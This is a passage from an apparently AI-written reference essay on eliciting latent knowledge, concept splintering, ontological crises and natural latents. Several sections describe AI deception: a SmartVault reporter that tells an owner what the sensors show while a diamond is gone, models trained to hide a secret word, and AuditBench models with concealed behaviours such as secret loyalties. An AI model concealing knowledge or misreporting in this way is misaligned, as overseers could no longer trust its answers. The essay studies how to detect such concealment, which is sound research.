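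Adding a third head might help, but the honest reporter could still be missing from the heads if its feature is hard to learn. This happened to the hardest of four pictures in an earlier test of DivDis. Daniels and colleagues also warn that heads can disagree because of unrelated features, and they think this is more likely here because the untrusted cases are consistently harder.

Redwood's own data contain another candidate, "nobody interfered with the sensors". In half of the code that Roger and colleagues generated, the diamond is there and all the sensors show it, but at least one would have shown it even if the diamond had gone. They kept these cases in the training data but removed them from the test set, because a detector for either concept would discourage an AI from tampering. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves a gap for ELK, because you can't tell from a high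 score which of the two concepts a probe or a head has learned. An owner who asks whether the diamond is there could get a false "no" because somebody had also left a piece of shiny glass in the vault.

The rule for choosing the honest head, which is to pick the one that answers "no" more often, has a similar weakness. It works when the other head answers according to the sensors, but it picks the wrong head when the other one answers "no" whenever there is any interference.

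DivDis usually chooses by having a person label the most disputed cases, which could do even more harm. In the vault, these would be scenes where the diamond is gone but the footage shows it in place. If the owner judged by the footage, she would label them "present" and keep the human simulator (this reference's own inference). She could avoid this by opening the vault, and the disputes would help her choose which scenes to check. But ARC's hardest cases involve tampering that no available check exposes.

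A solution to splintering would therefore give ELK a list of candidate reporters. The list may leave out the honest one, and a person may be unable to recognise it if it is there. Armstrong's remedy for an uncertain choice, to act cautiously on all the candidates, could still help the SmartVault, which could reject any plan that even one head classified as unsafe. This would rule out some good plans, and would be safe only if at least one head correctly reported each theft.

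### Newer ways to read a model's knowledge

The obvious alternative to a probe is to ask the model. Roger and colleagues expect this to fail in the cases that matter most, because the human text a model is trained on contains many examples of what people believe but no answers that required superhuman understanding. They think a prompt would probably elicit "humans think there is a diamond".

More recently, researchers have looked for knowledge that a model conceals. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the model's training data nor its prompt. They recovered the word with methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs, and also with methods that examine its activations. One method that examines activations,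 the *logit lens*, converts activations from intermediate layers into the words they would favour if the model stopped there.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training a second persona inside the model to report what the first one leaves out. It contrasts this with LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a decoder to interpret another model's activations. Answers in words are easier to use than a probe's score, and a person can ask follow-up questions. But if such a system learns only from answers people can check, it has the same problem as ARC's reporter, because reporting what the model knows and reporting what a person would believe fit the training data equally well.

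The tests have mostly used facts that people can already state. *MechELK* (2026) evaluates its method on the quirky models and on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods from language models, and scores each answer against a known truth. In 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, that they were trained not to admit. The researchers implanted each behaviour, so they can describe it. A secret word is also an ordinary word. These experiments test whether a method can reveal what a model conceals, but not whether it can translate a concept that people lack.

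Mallen and colleagues note that in a subject where experts really struggle, researchers would have no true answers to score a method against. They therefore use questions with known answers and withhold the answers to the hard ones from the probe, to test whether it can generalize beyond the labels it was trained on. The concept is still familiar, however, because a large sum is true in the same sense as a small one.

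A closer test would give the labellers a poorer set of concepts than the experimenters have. It could start from ARC's version of the Game of Life, in which people see only how many cells are alive in each large block. The experimenters could label simple cases in terms of those counts, train a network on the individual cells, and use the full grid to check the reporter's answers (this reference's own suggestion).

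### The five questions

Neither the overseers nor the models acquire a new world model in these experiments. The researchers deliberately withhold information from the overseers, and training gives the quirky models a second way to answer.

Researchers can partly inspect the machine's model. A probe trained with the hidden truth shows that the information is present and that a simple classifier can extract it. In Bob's contexts, such a probe recovers about 98% of the gap, but an overseer who doesn't know the truth can't run this check.

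The two models are probably closely related, because the language models learned from text and code that people wrote. A single direction in the activations often corresponds well to "true". ARC's worst case, a predictor with no simple counterpart to the human concept, remains untested.

Nearly every question is built to have a right answer. A program can check whether the list contains the diamond, and arithmetic gives the answers to the sums. The stories are an exception, because both the measurements and the "truth" about whether the fictional AI will meet its target are GPT-4's opinions.

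A method succeeds here if it ranks real outcomes above fakes, or true claims above false ones, more often than its rivals do. A method with an AUROC of 0.985 still misorders about one random pair in 67 (this reference's arithmetic). ARC could reject a method over a single clear case of that kind.

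## The unlicensed pilot and the mirror-imaged dog: whether extending a concept requires knowing values

Almost every question in those experiments had a right answer, and ARC cares about questions of that kind. One aim of ELK is to avoid having to teach a machine human values. If a person can get true answers about what a plan will do, she can judge the plan by her own values. Christiano and colleagues published their report in December 2021 and asked for feedback. A reply in February 2022 argued that facts and values don't separate so easily, and that a solution to ELK with a guarantee of safety would extend human concepts far beyond anything people had labelled, without having been told what people value. Its writers find this implausible and suspect that no such solution exists, but they looked for a proof and did not find one.

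### A reporter that trains its successor

Let C be the set of cases in which a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" has a correct yes-or-no answer. People can label only a smaller, easy subset, E₀. A reporter is *conservative* if it never answers yes when the truth is no, although it may answer no when the truth is yes. It is *helpful* relative to an easy set if it answers yes to at least one case outside that set. A reporter that always answers no is conservative but not helpful. A reporter that is both must be right about at least one case that people can't label.

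The reporter works from a record of the predictor's intermediate calculations, but some predictors' records would contain nothing useful. A gigantic lookup table, for example, could predict the footage perfectly without computing anything about diamonds. The argument therefore requires the method to work only when the predictor "does useful computation", meaning that some simple function of the record gives a conservative and helpful reporter. Given such a predictor and labelled examples from the easy set, the method must find a reporter with both properties.

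Suppose the easy set contains the plans that use only one of the vault's actuators, and the first reporter answers yes to some plans that use two. Because the reporter is conservative, those answers are correct, and the designers can add the plans to the training data as if a person had labelled them. They then train a new predictor and look for a reporter that is helpful relative to the larger easy set E₁, so it must answer yes to some case outside it. They keep all the reporters and accept a yes from any of them, which is safe because none gives a false yes. To get new useful computation in later rounds, they can record other sensor data or change the prediction task, for example by having a predictor work out the lower half of each video frame from the upper half.

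If C is finite and another useful predictor can always be found, the procedure ends with every yes case covered. According to the reply, it ends only when the easy set has grown to include all of C. That is slightly wrong (this reference's own correction), because the procedure adds only yes cases, and no reporter can be both conservative and helpful once none are left to add. The result is the same, since the right answer for every remaining case is no. Starting from people's labels for some simple scenes, the procedure would give the right answer for every scene in C, however strange.

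### Licences and mirror images

The reply casts doubt on this with an example of how people extend their own concepts. The organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, for legal and practical reasons. Whether a pilot had a licence was a matter of fact. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers had little difficulty classifying this pilot, but there was more than one sensible way to do it, and they chose according to their goals.

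One of the writers later gave a more worrying example. A robot surgeon considers a plan that would turn a pet dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ would work, and an owner who asked "Will the dog be healthy?" might well be told yes. But many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and a mirror-imaged dog would starve because it could not live on any food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of this property would find nothing wrong even after an autopsy. A mirror-imaged diamond, by contrast, is fine, and its owner would want the reporter to answer that it is still in the vault.

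Moving or rotating a dog is harmless, but mirroring it is fatal. The writer thinks a system would have to know what we value about dogs to know which of these simple geometric changes goes too far. According to the reply, the method needs to understand human values whether it stops extending a concept at the right point or extends it without limit. Yet the training data contained only answers to factual questions.

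The example supports a weaker claim. Diamond's crystal lattice is identical to its mirror image, but a dog's proteins differ from theirs. A system that knew chemistry could work out, without knowing anyone's values, that mirroring changes what the dog can eat but leaves the diamond's lattice unchanged (this reference's own observation). Values are needed to decide which changes matter. Mirroring would also move a patch of brown fur from the dog's left ear to its right, which few owners would mind. It would reverse the pattern of tiny flaws in the diamond too, which might matter to an owner who planned to sell the stone, because a jeweller could no longer match it to its certificate.

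### Where the repetition could break down

Each round has to cover only one new case, so it may achieve little. In the reply's second example, a predictor translates Hungarian essays into English, and the question is whether an essay is about astrology. A critic imagined starting with simple essays of fewer than 100,000 characters and then adding one rule: if an essay ends in a space, delete the space and ask the existing reporter. Each round handles essays with one more trailing space. The rounds can continue forever, and every one is helpful, but the reporter never learns anything more about astrology. One of the reply's writers agreed that a better guarantee would promise some share of the remaining cases. If each round covered 10% of the yes cases still missing, 44 rounds would cover 99% of them (this reference's own arithmetic), but that is a much stronger assumption.

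Useful predictors may also run out. The reply assumes that there is always another one to find, and says it would be surprising to reach a point where no prediction task produced anything new. Several critics thought this was the weakest part of the argument. To meet the definition of a solution, a method only has to work from some suitable easy set, getting ARC from scenes people can label to scenes they can't. The repetition also needs the method to work from every larger set it creates along the way.

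Even a small error rate would make a mistake almost certain over many rounds. Suppose each round adds one new yes, and each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is 90% after 10 rounds, 37% after 100 and about 0.004% after 1,000 (this reference's own calculation). These figures are optimistic, because each false yes becomes a training label and makes later mistakes more likely.

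One of the writers suggested training several reporters on different kinds of sensor data, such as video and sound, and accepting a yes only when they all agree. This works if their mistakes are independent. A critic described a family of reporters for which it fails. The right answer is yes in half of all cases. Each reporter answers yes to its own random selection of those cases, and all of them wrongly answer yes to the same 1% of all cases. If each selects half of the true cases, about 4% of a single reporter's yes answers are wrong. When ten of them have to agree, 95% of the remaining yes answers are wrong, because the ten rarely all select the same true case but always share the same mistakes (this reference's own calculation). The family is artificial, but a good enough fake in the vault could produce shared mistakes like these.

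Other critics argued that repetition can't create information. If a reasoner has already drawn every conclusion its labels support, it can't learn anything from new labels it makes up from those conclusions. The writers accept this. They never proposed building the procedure, and they share the intuition that it can't work. But they point out that each round might draw only some of the available conclusions. The whole series would then amount to one long calculation from the original labels, and how far it could go would depend on how much those labels imply.

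A reader suggested that the paradox comes from treating the reporter's guesses as equal to the original labels. A method could instead extend a concept with less and less confidence as it moves away from the labelled cases. Another critic of the argument approved of this answer, and it seems right to me, though it gives up the guarantee.

### Saying "ambiguous"

The meaning of the set C also changes during the argument. At first C excludes cases in which the question has no clear answer, such as a diamond ground to dust on the vault floor. Later, the writers find it incredible that a method could answer for all of C, because they are thinking of situations that would make people revise their concepts. A critic pointed out that those situations should never have been in C. ARC likewise restricts ELK to "straightforward" questions. If C contains only clear cases, a method that answers for all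 of them would be impressive but not absurd. If C contains unclear cases too, there was never a good reason to expect another useful predictor in every round.

Another critic proposed letting the reporter answer "ambiguous". It would have to recognise the easy cases, solve some hard but clear ones and answer "ambiguous" on the rest. A planner could then look for futures in which the answer is a definite yes, much as the SmartVault's AI could treat unclear futures as bad. For example, to be sure that nobody is burning in a volcano, we can choose a future with nothing like a person near one.

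According to the writers, a reporter needs information about our values to determine when to give up. Suppose, for example, that people label pilots as "qualified" or "not qualified", and every pilot in the easy set is either licensed and experienced or neither. The remaining pilots are licensed beginners and unlicensed veterans. If "qualified" means licensed, only the beginners qualify, and if it means experienced, only the veterans do. The labels and the predictor are the same under both meanings, so the method has no basis for returning different reporters. A helpful reporter must answer yes for at least one of the two groups, and that answer is false under one of the meanings. So no method can guarantee from this information alone that its reporter is both conservative and helpful. This argument is this reference's own and extends a critic's simpler one.

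One of the writers objected that a similar argument would make all learning from examples impossible, since photographs labelled "cat" and "dog" also fit questions other than whether the animal is a cat or a dog. But ordinary learning doesn't guarantee that there will be no false positives.

The reporter can go further if both meanings agree on some of the remaining cases. A licensed veteran who flies in fog is qualified either way, even if no pilot in the training data flew in fog. A conservative reporter can answer yes to all such cases and has to stop where the candidate meanings differ, which is a stopping rule that doesn't refer to values.

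The rule depends on the list of candidates. A critic noted that the unqualified pilots in the training data might all happen to be named John, Sarah or Kelly. A reporter that counted "not named John, Sarah or Kelly" as a possible meaning of "qualified" would not approve a licensed veteran named Sarah. Somebody has to rule out such candidates, as with natural refactorings of a reward. For the dog, "has working organs" and "can live on dog food" both fit every healthy animal in the training data but disagree about the mirrored dog, so the reporter would correctly stop there. If its list also included "has the brown patch on the left ear", it would stop at harmless changes too.

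This suggests that knowing values matters less for safety than the reply claims, and more for usefulness. A reporter that knows little about what people want can still be safe if its list is long enough to include the intended meaning, but it will refuse many good plans. Knowing what people want would let it shorten the list.

That knowledge could also come from somewhere other than the labels. The question raised in the reply is where information about values could have entered, since the labels contained none. This reference's own objection is that a predictor that forecasts what people will do probably has to represent what they want, and the procedure trains a new predictor in every round. Something would still have to make the reporter use that information when it interprets a question about a dog.

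A solution to ELK would therefore not also solve splintering. It could answer the cases on which the reasonable meanings agree and supply facts about the others. The dog's owner could use it to learn that the animal will be unable to eat, and then reject the plan without anyone having settled what "healthy" means, but only if she thinks to ask the right question.

### Honour, gender and happiness

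The paragliding organisers knew what they wanted and only had to adjust a rule, but people are sometimes much less sure what they want. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) objects that descriptions of these crises usually use examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve them, and gives an example that its writer would not know how to resolve.

Armstrong gives three examples of concepts that splinter in his original work on model splintering. Honour has already splintered, gender is splintering and happiness probably will. He imagines Homer programming an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour, and Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, programming a Victorian one to "protect women". He asks how we would have advised them to define their terms. He rules out telling them to use our concepts, because ours will splinter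 too.

Such concepts are useful while one fact about a person predicts many others. In middle-class Victorian England, anyone who saw a person in a dress in public could infer that she couldn't vote, couldn't own property if married, and had to guard her virginity. By the 1960s, people in Britain could still sort one another roughly into two genders, but gender predicted far less about a person. As these facts stopped going together, Babbage's machine would have had to work out whether protecting women meant guarding their safety, property or chastity. More examples from 1850 would not have helped, because in them the three went together.

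Many of us still see happiness as one thing. We expect a happy person to have friends, good health, some freedom of action and interesting thoughts. We also expect her to have a sense of identity and to remember yesterday, although we rarely mention these. Armstrong is confident that happiness doesn't require being made of carbon. But he says there is no answer to whether someone without a continuous experience of life could be happy, and that future people will have to choose whether to extend the word that far. He doesn't think every choice is equally good, since a statue of a happy person clearly should not count as happy.

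### The robot that collected coins

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) asks whether people are already in such a crisis. It begins with a robot that uses a world model of everyday objects and simple psychology to find spare change around its owner's house. Then a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. Like de Blanc's agent, the robot can no longer apply its utility function, and it crashes.

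According to Wei Dai, people model the world with the self, other people and "dumb matter" as basic kinds of thing, and pain as a label attached to a person. Particle physics has no such kinds or labels. To be selfish, a person only has to treat the object marked "self" differently from the others, but an AI that modelled the world as particles would need a detailed description of which particles it was made of. People can still function after learning physics because they keep the old model and use the new one only for particular purposes. An engineer can use quantum mechanics at work without deciding which movements of particles amount to pain.

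A commenter objected that learning that apples consist of atoms had not made apples any harder to eat. A sceptic, asked when a fetus begins to feel morally significant pain, answered that it happens gradually and that this was no crisis either. They are probably right about daily life. Wei Dai is more concerned about a future in which people might exist as many copies running on different hardware or merge into group minds.

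Voting is an example of what could go wrong, as another commenter began to suggest. Suppose two people want a park and one wants a road, and the one who wants a road makes four copies of herself. The road wins five to two if each mind counts equally, but the park wins two to one if each original person counts equally (the numbers are this reference's own). "Everyone's view should count equally" has always meant both, and no discovery about the copies would show which one it meant.

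*Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology* (Kulveit, 2025) raises a similar problem about present-day AI. Digital minds don't need to think of the self as a single running instance, but they may come to do so because people shape them to resemble humans. If so, their ontology would match the human one more closely but describe their own situation less accurately.

The LessWrong forum's reference page *Ontological Crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Wei Dai disagrees, arguing that a world of gods, self, other people and matter differs very little from the same world without the gods. A critic replied that the change is enormous for someone who derives every duty from "We ought to do what God wants". Wei Dai doubted that anyone really holds such a view, given how often religious people break what they believe are God's commands. Both points are reasonable,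 and together they suggest that a crisis is severe when a person's goals depend heavily on whatever has disappeared, so a small change to the world model can do more damage than a large one.

Wei Dai also takes seriously the possibility that no acceptable translation of human values exists. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so a translation would have to follow from some principle. But evolution put our world models together piece by piece, and there may be no principle that fits them. One reader objected that the robot's problem has too many solutions rather than too few. Countless goals about particles would make the robot collect coins in an ordinary house, and these goals differ only in unfamiliar situations. Both could be true, since many translations may fit everything people have valued so far, with no principled reason to choose one over the others.

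Another reply was that our preferences already concern the real world. The world causes our mental picture of it, and we judge that picture, so together these steps assign a value to every state of the world. This resembles de Blanc's U∘φ, with the human brain as the translation φ. It works for apples, but it gives the wrong answer whenever something produces a reassuring picture in an unusual way, as in the SmartVault. Also, someone who has never encountered a group mind may have no settled picture of one to judge.

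### When no fact decides

De Blanc's approach would still give each of these concepts a definite extension. That keeps an agent from crashing, but it is a drawback here, because the approach would settle a moral question based on how two models predict sensor readings. Wei Dai hopes that a general algorithm for moving between ontologies might solve many ethical problems at once. For questions like the copied voter, I expect such an algorithm would hide the fact that a moral choice had been made, unless it also reported the other answers it could have given.

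Armstrong's framework can represent the problem better because it allows a concept to have several extensions and separates preferences that people have described badly from preferences that don't yet exist. When a person's own concept has splintered, the AI needs a way to resolve the ambiguity other than asking for more labels. Part of his answer is to prevent such situations. For example, we don't need a theory of how to treat a race of willing slaves if nobody creates one.

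He also suggests teaching an AI broad aims such as "prevent slavery" and having it interpret them more strictly as the world becomes less familiar. The AI would score a future by a *soft minimum* of its scores under the natural extensions. One common version is −(1/β) ln(average of e^(−βr)), where r is the score under each extension and β sets the strictness. As β grows, the result moves from the average score towards the lowest. If a future scores 1 under one extension and 0 under another, the average is 0.5, but the soft minimum is 0.38 for β = 1 and 0.07 for β = 10 (this reference's own calculation). An AI with a high β would avoid any future that looks like slavery under even one reasonable reading. This makes sense for preventing disasters, but it could block changes that people would welcome on reflection, including some that our ancestors would have thought dishonourable.

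ELK leaves the choice to people and gives them better information. Voters could learn how often a person's copies come to disagree with her, and a patient could learn what she would remember after an operation. Such information often changes people's minds, and some apparent conflicts of value may disappear once everyone knows the facts. People have to settle any remaining conflict among themselves, because even a perfectly honest reporter can't help them further.

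### The five questions

In the paragliding example, the organisers' own concept changes when the pilot arrives. In the dog example, the machine has information about chemistry that the owner lacks. The features that the concepts of honour and gender each grouped together stopped occurring together because societies changed. Copied minds would split the concept of a person for everybody, including the machine's designer.

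Nobody can write down the human model in full. People can report what they would say about a familiar case, but those reports reveal little about cases they have never considered. The method in the 2022 reply is allowed to record every step of the predictor's calculation, but that record doesn't show what the steps mean.

The new concepts usually refine the old ones, as when "qualified" splits into "licensed" and "experienced". Physics doesn't replace the self or pain the way it replaced the ether, because people keep using the everyday model alongside the new one.

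The case of the starving dog has a right answer, since almost any owner who understood the plan would reject it. The case of the unlicensed veteran has several acceptable answers, and which one to choose depends on the organisers' purposes. In the cases of the copied voter and the being without continuous experience, people may have no purpose that determines the answer, and they would then have to form one.

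In the 2022 argument, a machine succeeds if it never gives a false yes and gives at least one new true yes. That standard can't apply where there is no correct answer. In those cases, a reasonable aim is for the machine to notice the split, explain what depends on it and not choose before people have had a chance to.

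## The bias of a coin: when two models must share a concept

The labels "qualified" and "not qualified" fitted at least two concepts, and the predictor's workings gave no reason to prefer either. John Wentworth and David Lorell study the opposite situation, in which two agents with the same predictions have to share a concept even if their models otherwise differ. If human concepts had to be shared in this way, the same mathematics would help with all three problems. After an ontological crisis, the agent's new model would still contain whatever the old goal referred to. Armstrong's map from new environments to old ones would exist without anyone supplying it. The mathematics would also explain why ARC's direct translator should exist, which Christiano and colleagues assume but can't justify.

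### What two batches of flips have in common

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the example of Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. If the first batch has 700 heads, she expects about 700 in the second. But if somebody told her the bias, the first batch would no longer help her predict the second. Either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias quite accurately.

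A *latent* variable is part of a model that the agent never observes directly, like the bias here. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations and Λ a latent. Λ satisfies *mediation* if the observations are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

It satisfies *redundancy* if each observation alone is enough to work it out:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

H(Λ | X₁) is the *conditional entropy*, the average number of bits about Λ that someone who knows X₁ still lacks. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The approximate version allows up to ε_med bits of dependence between the observations once Λ is known, and up to ε_red bits for each conditional entropy.

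Temperature is a physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, we can work out the temperature from any moderately large chunk, and once we know it, distant chunks are roughly independent.

### Why one agent's latent fixes another's

Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another variable Λ′ is redundant over them. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Λ then determines Λ′, and that in the approximate case

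H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

The reason is that Λ′ can be worked out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Given Λ, the observations are independent, so the two results are independent too. But the results always match, and independent results can always match only if neither varies. So once Λ is fixed, Λ′ is fixed too. In the approximate case, each way of working out Λ′ contributes an error of ε_red, and any remaining dependence between the observations contributes ε_med.

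The coin's bias mediates perfectly. Carol's median (whether most flips in a batch were heads) is nearly redundant, because someone who sees only the second batch is missing, on average, 0.058 bits about the first batch's median. The bias therefore determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two clerks' errors separately halves this bound to 0.058 bits, since the first clerk makes no mistakes.

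A second theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, whose latents both mediate between the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" part follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂.

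Alice can check the two conditions in her own model without looking inside Bob's, which would be very useful if Bob were a neural network. But the theorem makes several assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every possible pair of observations.
- They agree on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂.
- Bob's latents explain all the dependence between the two observations, at least according to his own model.
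- Alice has a natural latent, which many pairs of observations do not allow.

Even then, the theorem only proves that a suitable function exists. It doesn't show where in Bob's model to find the function's inputs or how to learn the function from examples. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

### The cost of approximation

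A little noise can destroy an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, a post from June 2026, gives the example of a random bit and its copy, where the bit is an exact natural latent between the two. If a random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, the two still share 0.955 bits of information, but two observers who each see only one of them can no longer compute anything informative that is certain to match.

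With noise, the two conditions pull against each other. For any latent and any pair of observations, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* derives the identity

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

Here I stands for mutual information. The two terms on the left measure how much information about Λ each observer could gain from the other. The last term on the right is the dependence that Λ leaves unexplained.

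The coin example illustrates the trade-off. Carol's two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the next table compares three candidates for the concept they have in common. The figures for the tenths and for what the median leaves unexplained are this reference's own calculations.

| Candidate | Bits missing from one batch that the other supplies (worse case) | Shared bits left unexplained |
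|---|---|---|
| The exact bias | 0.5 | 0 |
| The first batch's share of heads, rounded down to a tenth | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| The first batch's median | 0.06 | 2.9 |

The 0.5 in the first row hardly changes as the batches grow. A second batch of the same size always halves the variance of Carol's estimate, and that is worth half a bit however much data she already has. The same post calculates the best possible compromise for two camera feeds with normally distributed readings. As the feeds become almost identical, the larger of the two errors can't fall below about a fifth of a bit.

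A fifth of a bit is small compared with the information in a rich concept, so this need not be a serious problem. But wherever there is noise, two models can only nearly share a concept, and the cases where their versions differ may be the ones that matter.

The foundations have also been uncertain. An older definition allowed a natural latent to contain random noise, and Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that whenever such a latent exists, a noise-free one of similar accuracy does too. Their first proof had a fatal flaw. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes counterexamples in which one step of that proof had unbounded error, though numerical evidence still favoured the conjecture. *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* presented a new proof in August 2026.

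### An agent that has just changed its predictions

An agent usually replaces its world model because the old one made a wrong prediction, so the assumption that both models make the same predictions tends to fail when the agent needs the theorem. For instance, De Blanc's two corridor models differ in how many steps the agent needs to reach the right end.

Two models can make nearly equal predictions and still not share a concept, as Wentworth and Lorell had already found in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. Suppose Alice is almost certain that a channel copies a million-bit message from its input to its output, and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ (about one in a quadrillion) to the output being unrelated noise. Bob considers the same two possibilities but reverses the probabilities. Their predictions differ by about 50 bits of Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is tiny next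 to a million. For Alice, the message is very nearly a natural latent between input and output. Bob thinks input and output are almost independent, so for him a latent that contains no information, a million bits less than Alice's, is very nearly natural.

An agent can easily acquire 50 bits of evidence. Suppose it assumes that Carol used one coin throughout, and assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to somebody having swapped it for a coin with an unrelated bias between the batches. If the first batch has 400 heads and the second has 600, the flips favour a swap by about 54 bits, and the agent now considers a swap about 94% likely (this reference's own calculation). "The bias of the coin" used to be one number that both batches revealed, but now it is two. An agent told to keep the coin if its bias is above one half therefore has to decide which coin that means, and the theorem doesn't help with that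 decision.

Some commenters doubted that this instability was a fault. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Another thought that realistic agents would keep two separate sets of concepts and a probability for each, rather than blend them. Both remarks are sensible as accounts of learning, but neither solves the original problem for a designer whose goal uses the old concepts.

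Wentworth and Lorell have partial repairs. One constructs a latent by *resampling*, drawing each observation afresh from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the data. A more general bound exists, but it gets worse as the number of observations grows. In comments on the forum version of *Natural Latents*, they say that a version of the theory based on Solomonoff induction, which weighs every computable hypothesis, does tolerate small differences in predictions.

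An agent can also restrict the theorem to the observations on which its old and new models agree. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists use this to choose concepts that will survive a change of theory. It works well for temperature, but it would not have worked for motion through the ether, because no measurement ever revealed such motion, so it was never redundant over any observations. The goal "stand on the third square" has a similar weakness, because the interior squares all produce the same sensor symbol. The ether and third-square applications are this reference's own.

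### A red furred cube

In a factory that handles only ordinary rubes and bleggs, we can tell an object's kind from its colour or its texture alone, and the two are independent once we know the kind. "Rube or blegg" is therefore an exact natural latent between colour and texture. Any model that fully explains why red objects are smooth has to contain that latent.

Now suppose that 1% of the objects are red and furred, 1% are blue and smooth, and the rest are rubes and bleggs in equal numbers. "Red" is still close to natural, because it leaves no dependence unexplained and someone who knows only an object's texture lacks 0.14 bits of information about its colour. But "smooth" is equally close to natural. The theorem guarantees that each nearly determines the other, and they do agree about 98% of the objects, but they disagree about every red furred cube (this reference's own calculation).

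The guarantee holds only on average, but a goal splinters in rare cases that barely affect the average. An agent that can manufacture objects could also make those cases common.

The theory does better with the cube's individual properties. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* starts from the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car, given that each could be a natural latent over the parts of its own object, and proves a theorem meant to help answer it. According to a comment on the same post, a suitable redness latent would carry over to a new collection of some red cars and some red ink without anyone recalculating it. So the theory could give two agents good reason to agree that the cube is red and furred, though they could still disagree about whether it is a rube.

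### A vault with two cameras

Suppose the SmartVault has two cameras. The diamond is there 45% of the time and visibly gone 45% of the time. In the remaining 10%, a thief has taken it and left a fake that fools both cameras. "The vault looks full" is an exact natural latent between the two pictures, because either picture reveals it and the pictures are independent once it is known. "The diamond is there" fails both conditions. Seeing one picture leaves an average of 0.38 bits of uncertainty about it, which seeing the other does not reduce. The two pictures also remain correlated among the cases where the diamond is gone (this reference's own calculation).

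Here the theorem guarantees a translation of the wrong concept. Any model that explains why the pictures match must contain the concept "the vault looks full", which is what the human simulator reports. A commenter on *Natural Latents* raised the general problem that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining.

The owner might do better with a wider set of observations. A real diamond presses on the pedestal and scratches glass, and a jeweller could recognise it next week. Over many such observations, "the diamond is there" could be close to a natural latent, which would give ARC a reason to expect that a direct translator exists. But the owner and the AI would have to make the same predictions about those observations, including in cases of tampering that only the AI understands. Somebody would still have to find the translator, and the theorem doesn't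 change the fact that the two reporters do equally well in training.

Sam Eisenstat's *condensation* is another recent theory of shared concepts. According to *Elementary Condensation*, the theory claims that a body of data has correct concepts, and that any two agents who organise the data well enough will agree on them. *Condensation and Relevance* explains that the theory, like natural latents, assumes that the agents already agree on a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. If a thief can fake the instruments, condensation probably faces the same difficulty in the vault.

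### Do separately trained networks match?

Agents might share concepts in practice even where no theorem requires it. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must do nearly all the work of picking out possible meanings before they hear the word. Evidence about machines comes mostly from comparing neural networks.

Much of this research concerns the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they suggested that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow and improve, even if one learns from pictures and another from text, because all of them approach a representation of the world's true statistical structure. They tested this by checking whether different networks place the same items close together. A program can, for example,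 list each item's ten nearest neighbours in two networks and count how many appear on both lists. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to.

Gröger and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they checked how much similarity could arise by chance. Larger networks can get higher scores without being more alike in any interesting way, partly because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. The number of pairs grows from 144 for two 12-layer networks to 2,304 for two 48-layer networks (this reference's own arithmetic). To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores they got after shuffling which items corresponded.

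After the correction, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities between items, largely stopped rising with network size, according to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026). Larger networks still agreed more about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend when applied to a maximum over layers. They conclude that whether the whole pattern converges remains an open question.

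*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity score (CKA) of 0.864 between language models with random parameters and only 0.612 between trained ones. Similar architecture alone can therefore produce a high score, and in these models training reduced it. The trained models, which had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, were most alike in the layers that process the input and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

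*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tests more directly for shared meaning. Concepts on related topics formed clear clusters in three of four models, but synonyms with different wording did so in only one. We would expect roughly this result if the models had learned which words occur together in similar training texts, and less so if they had all found the same underlying concepts. The paper leaves the question open.

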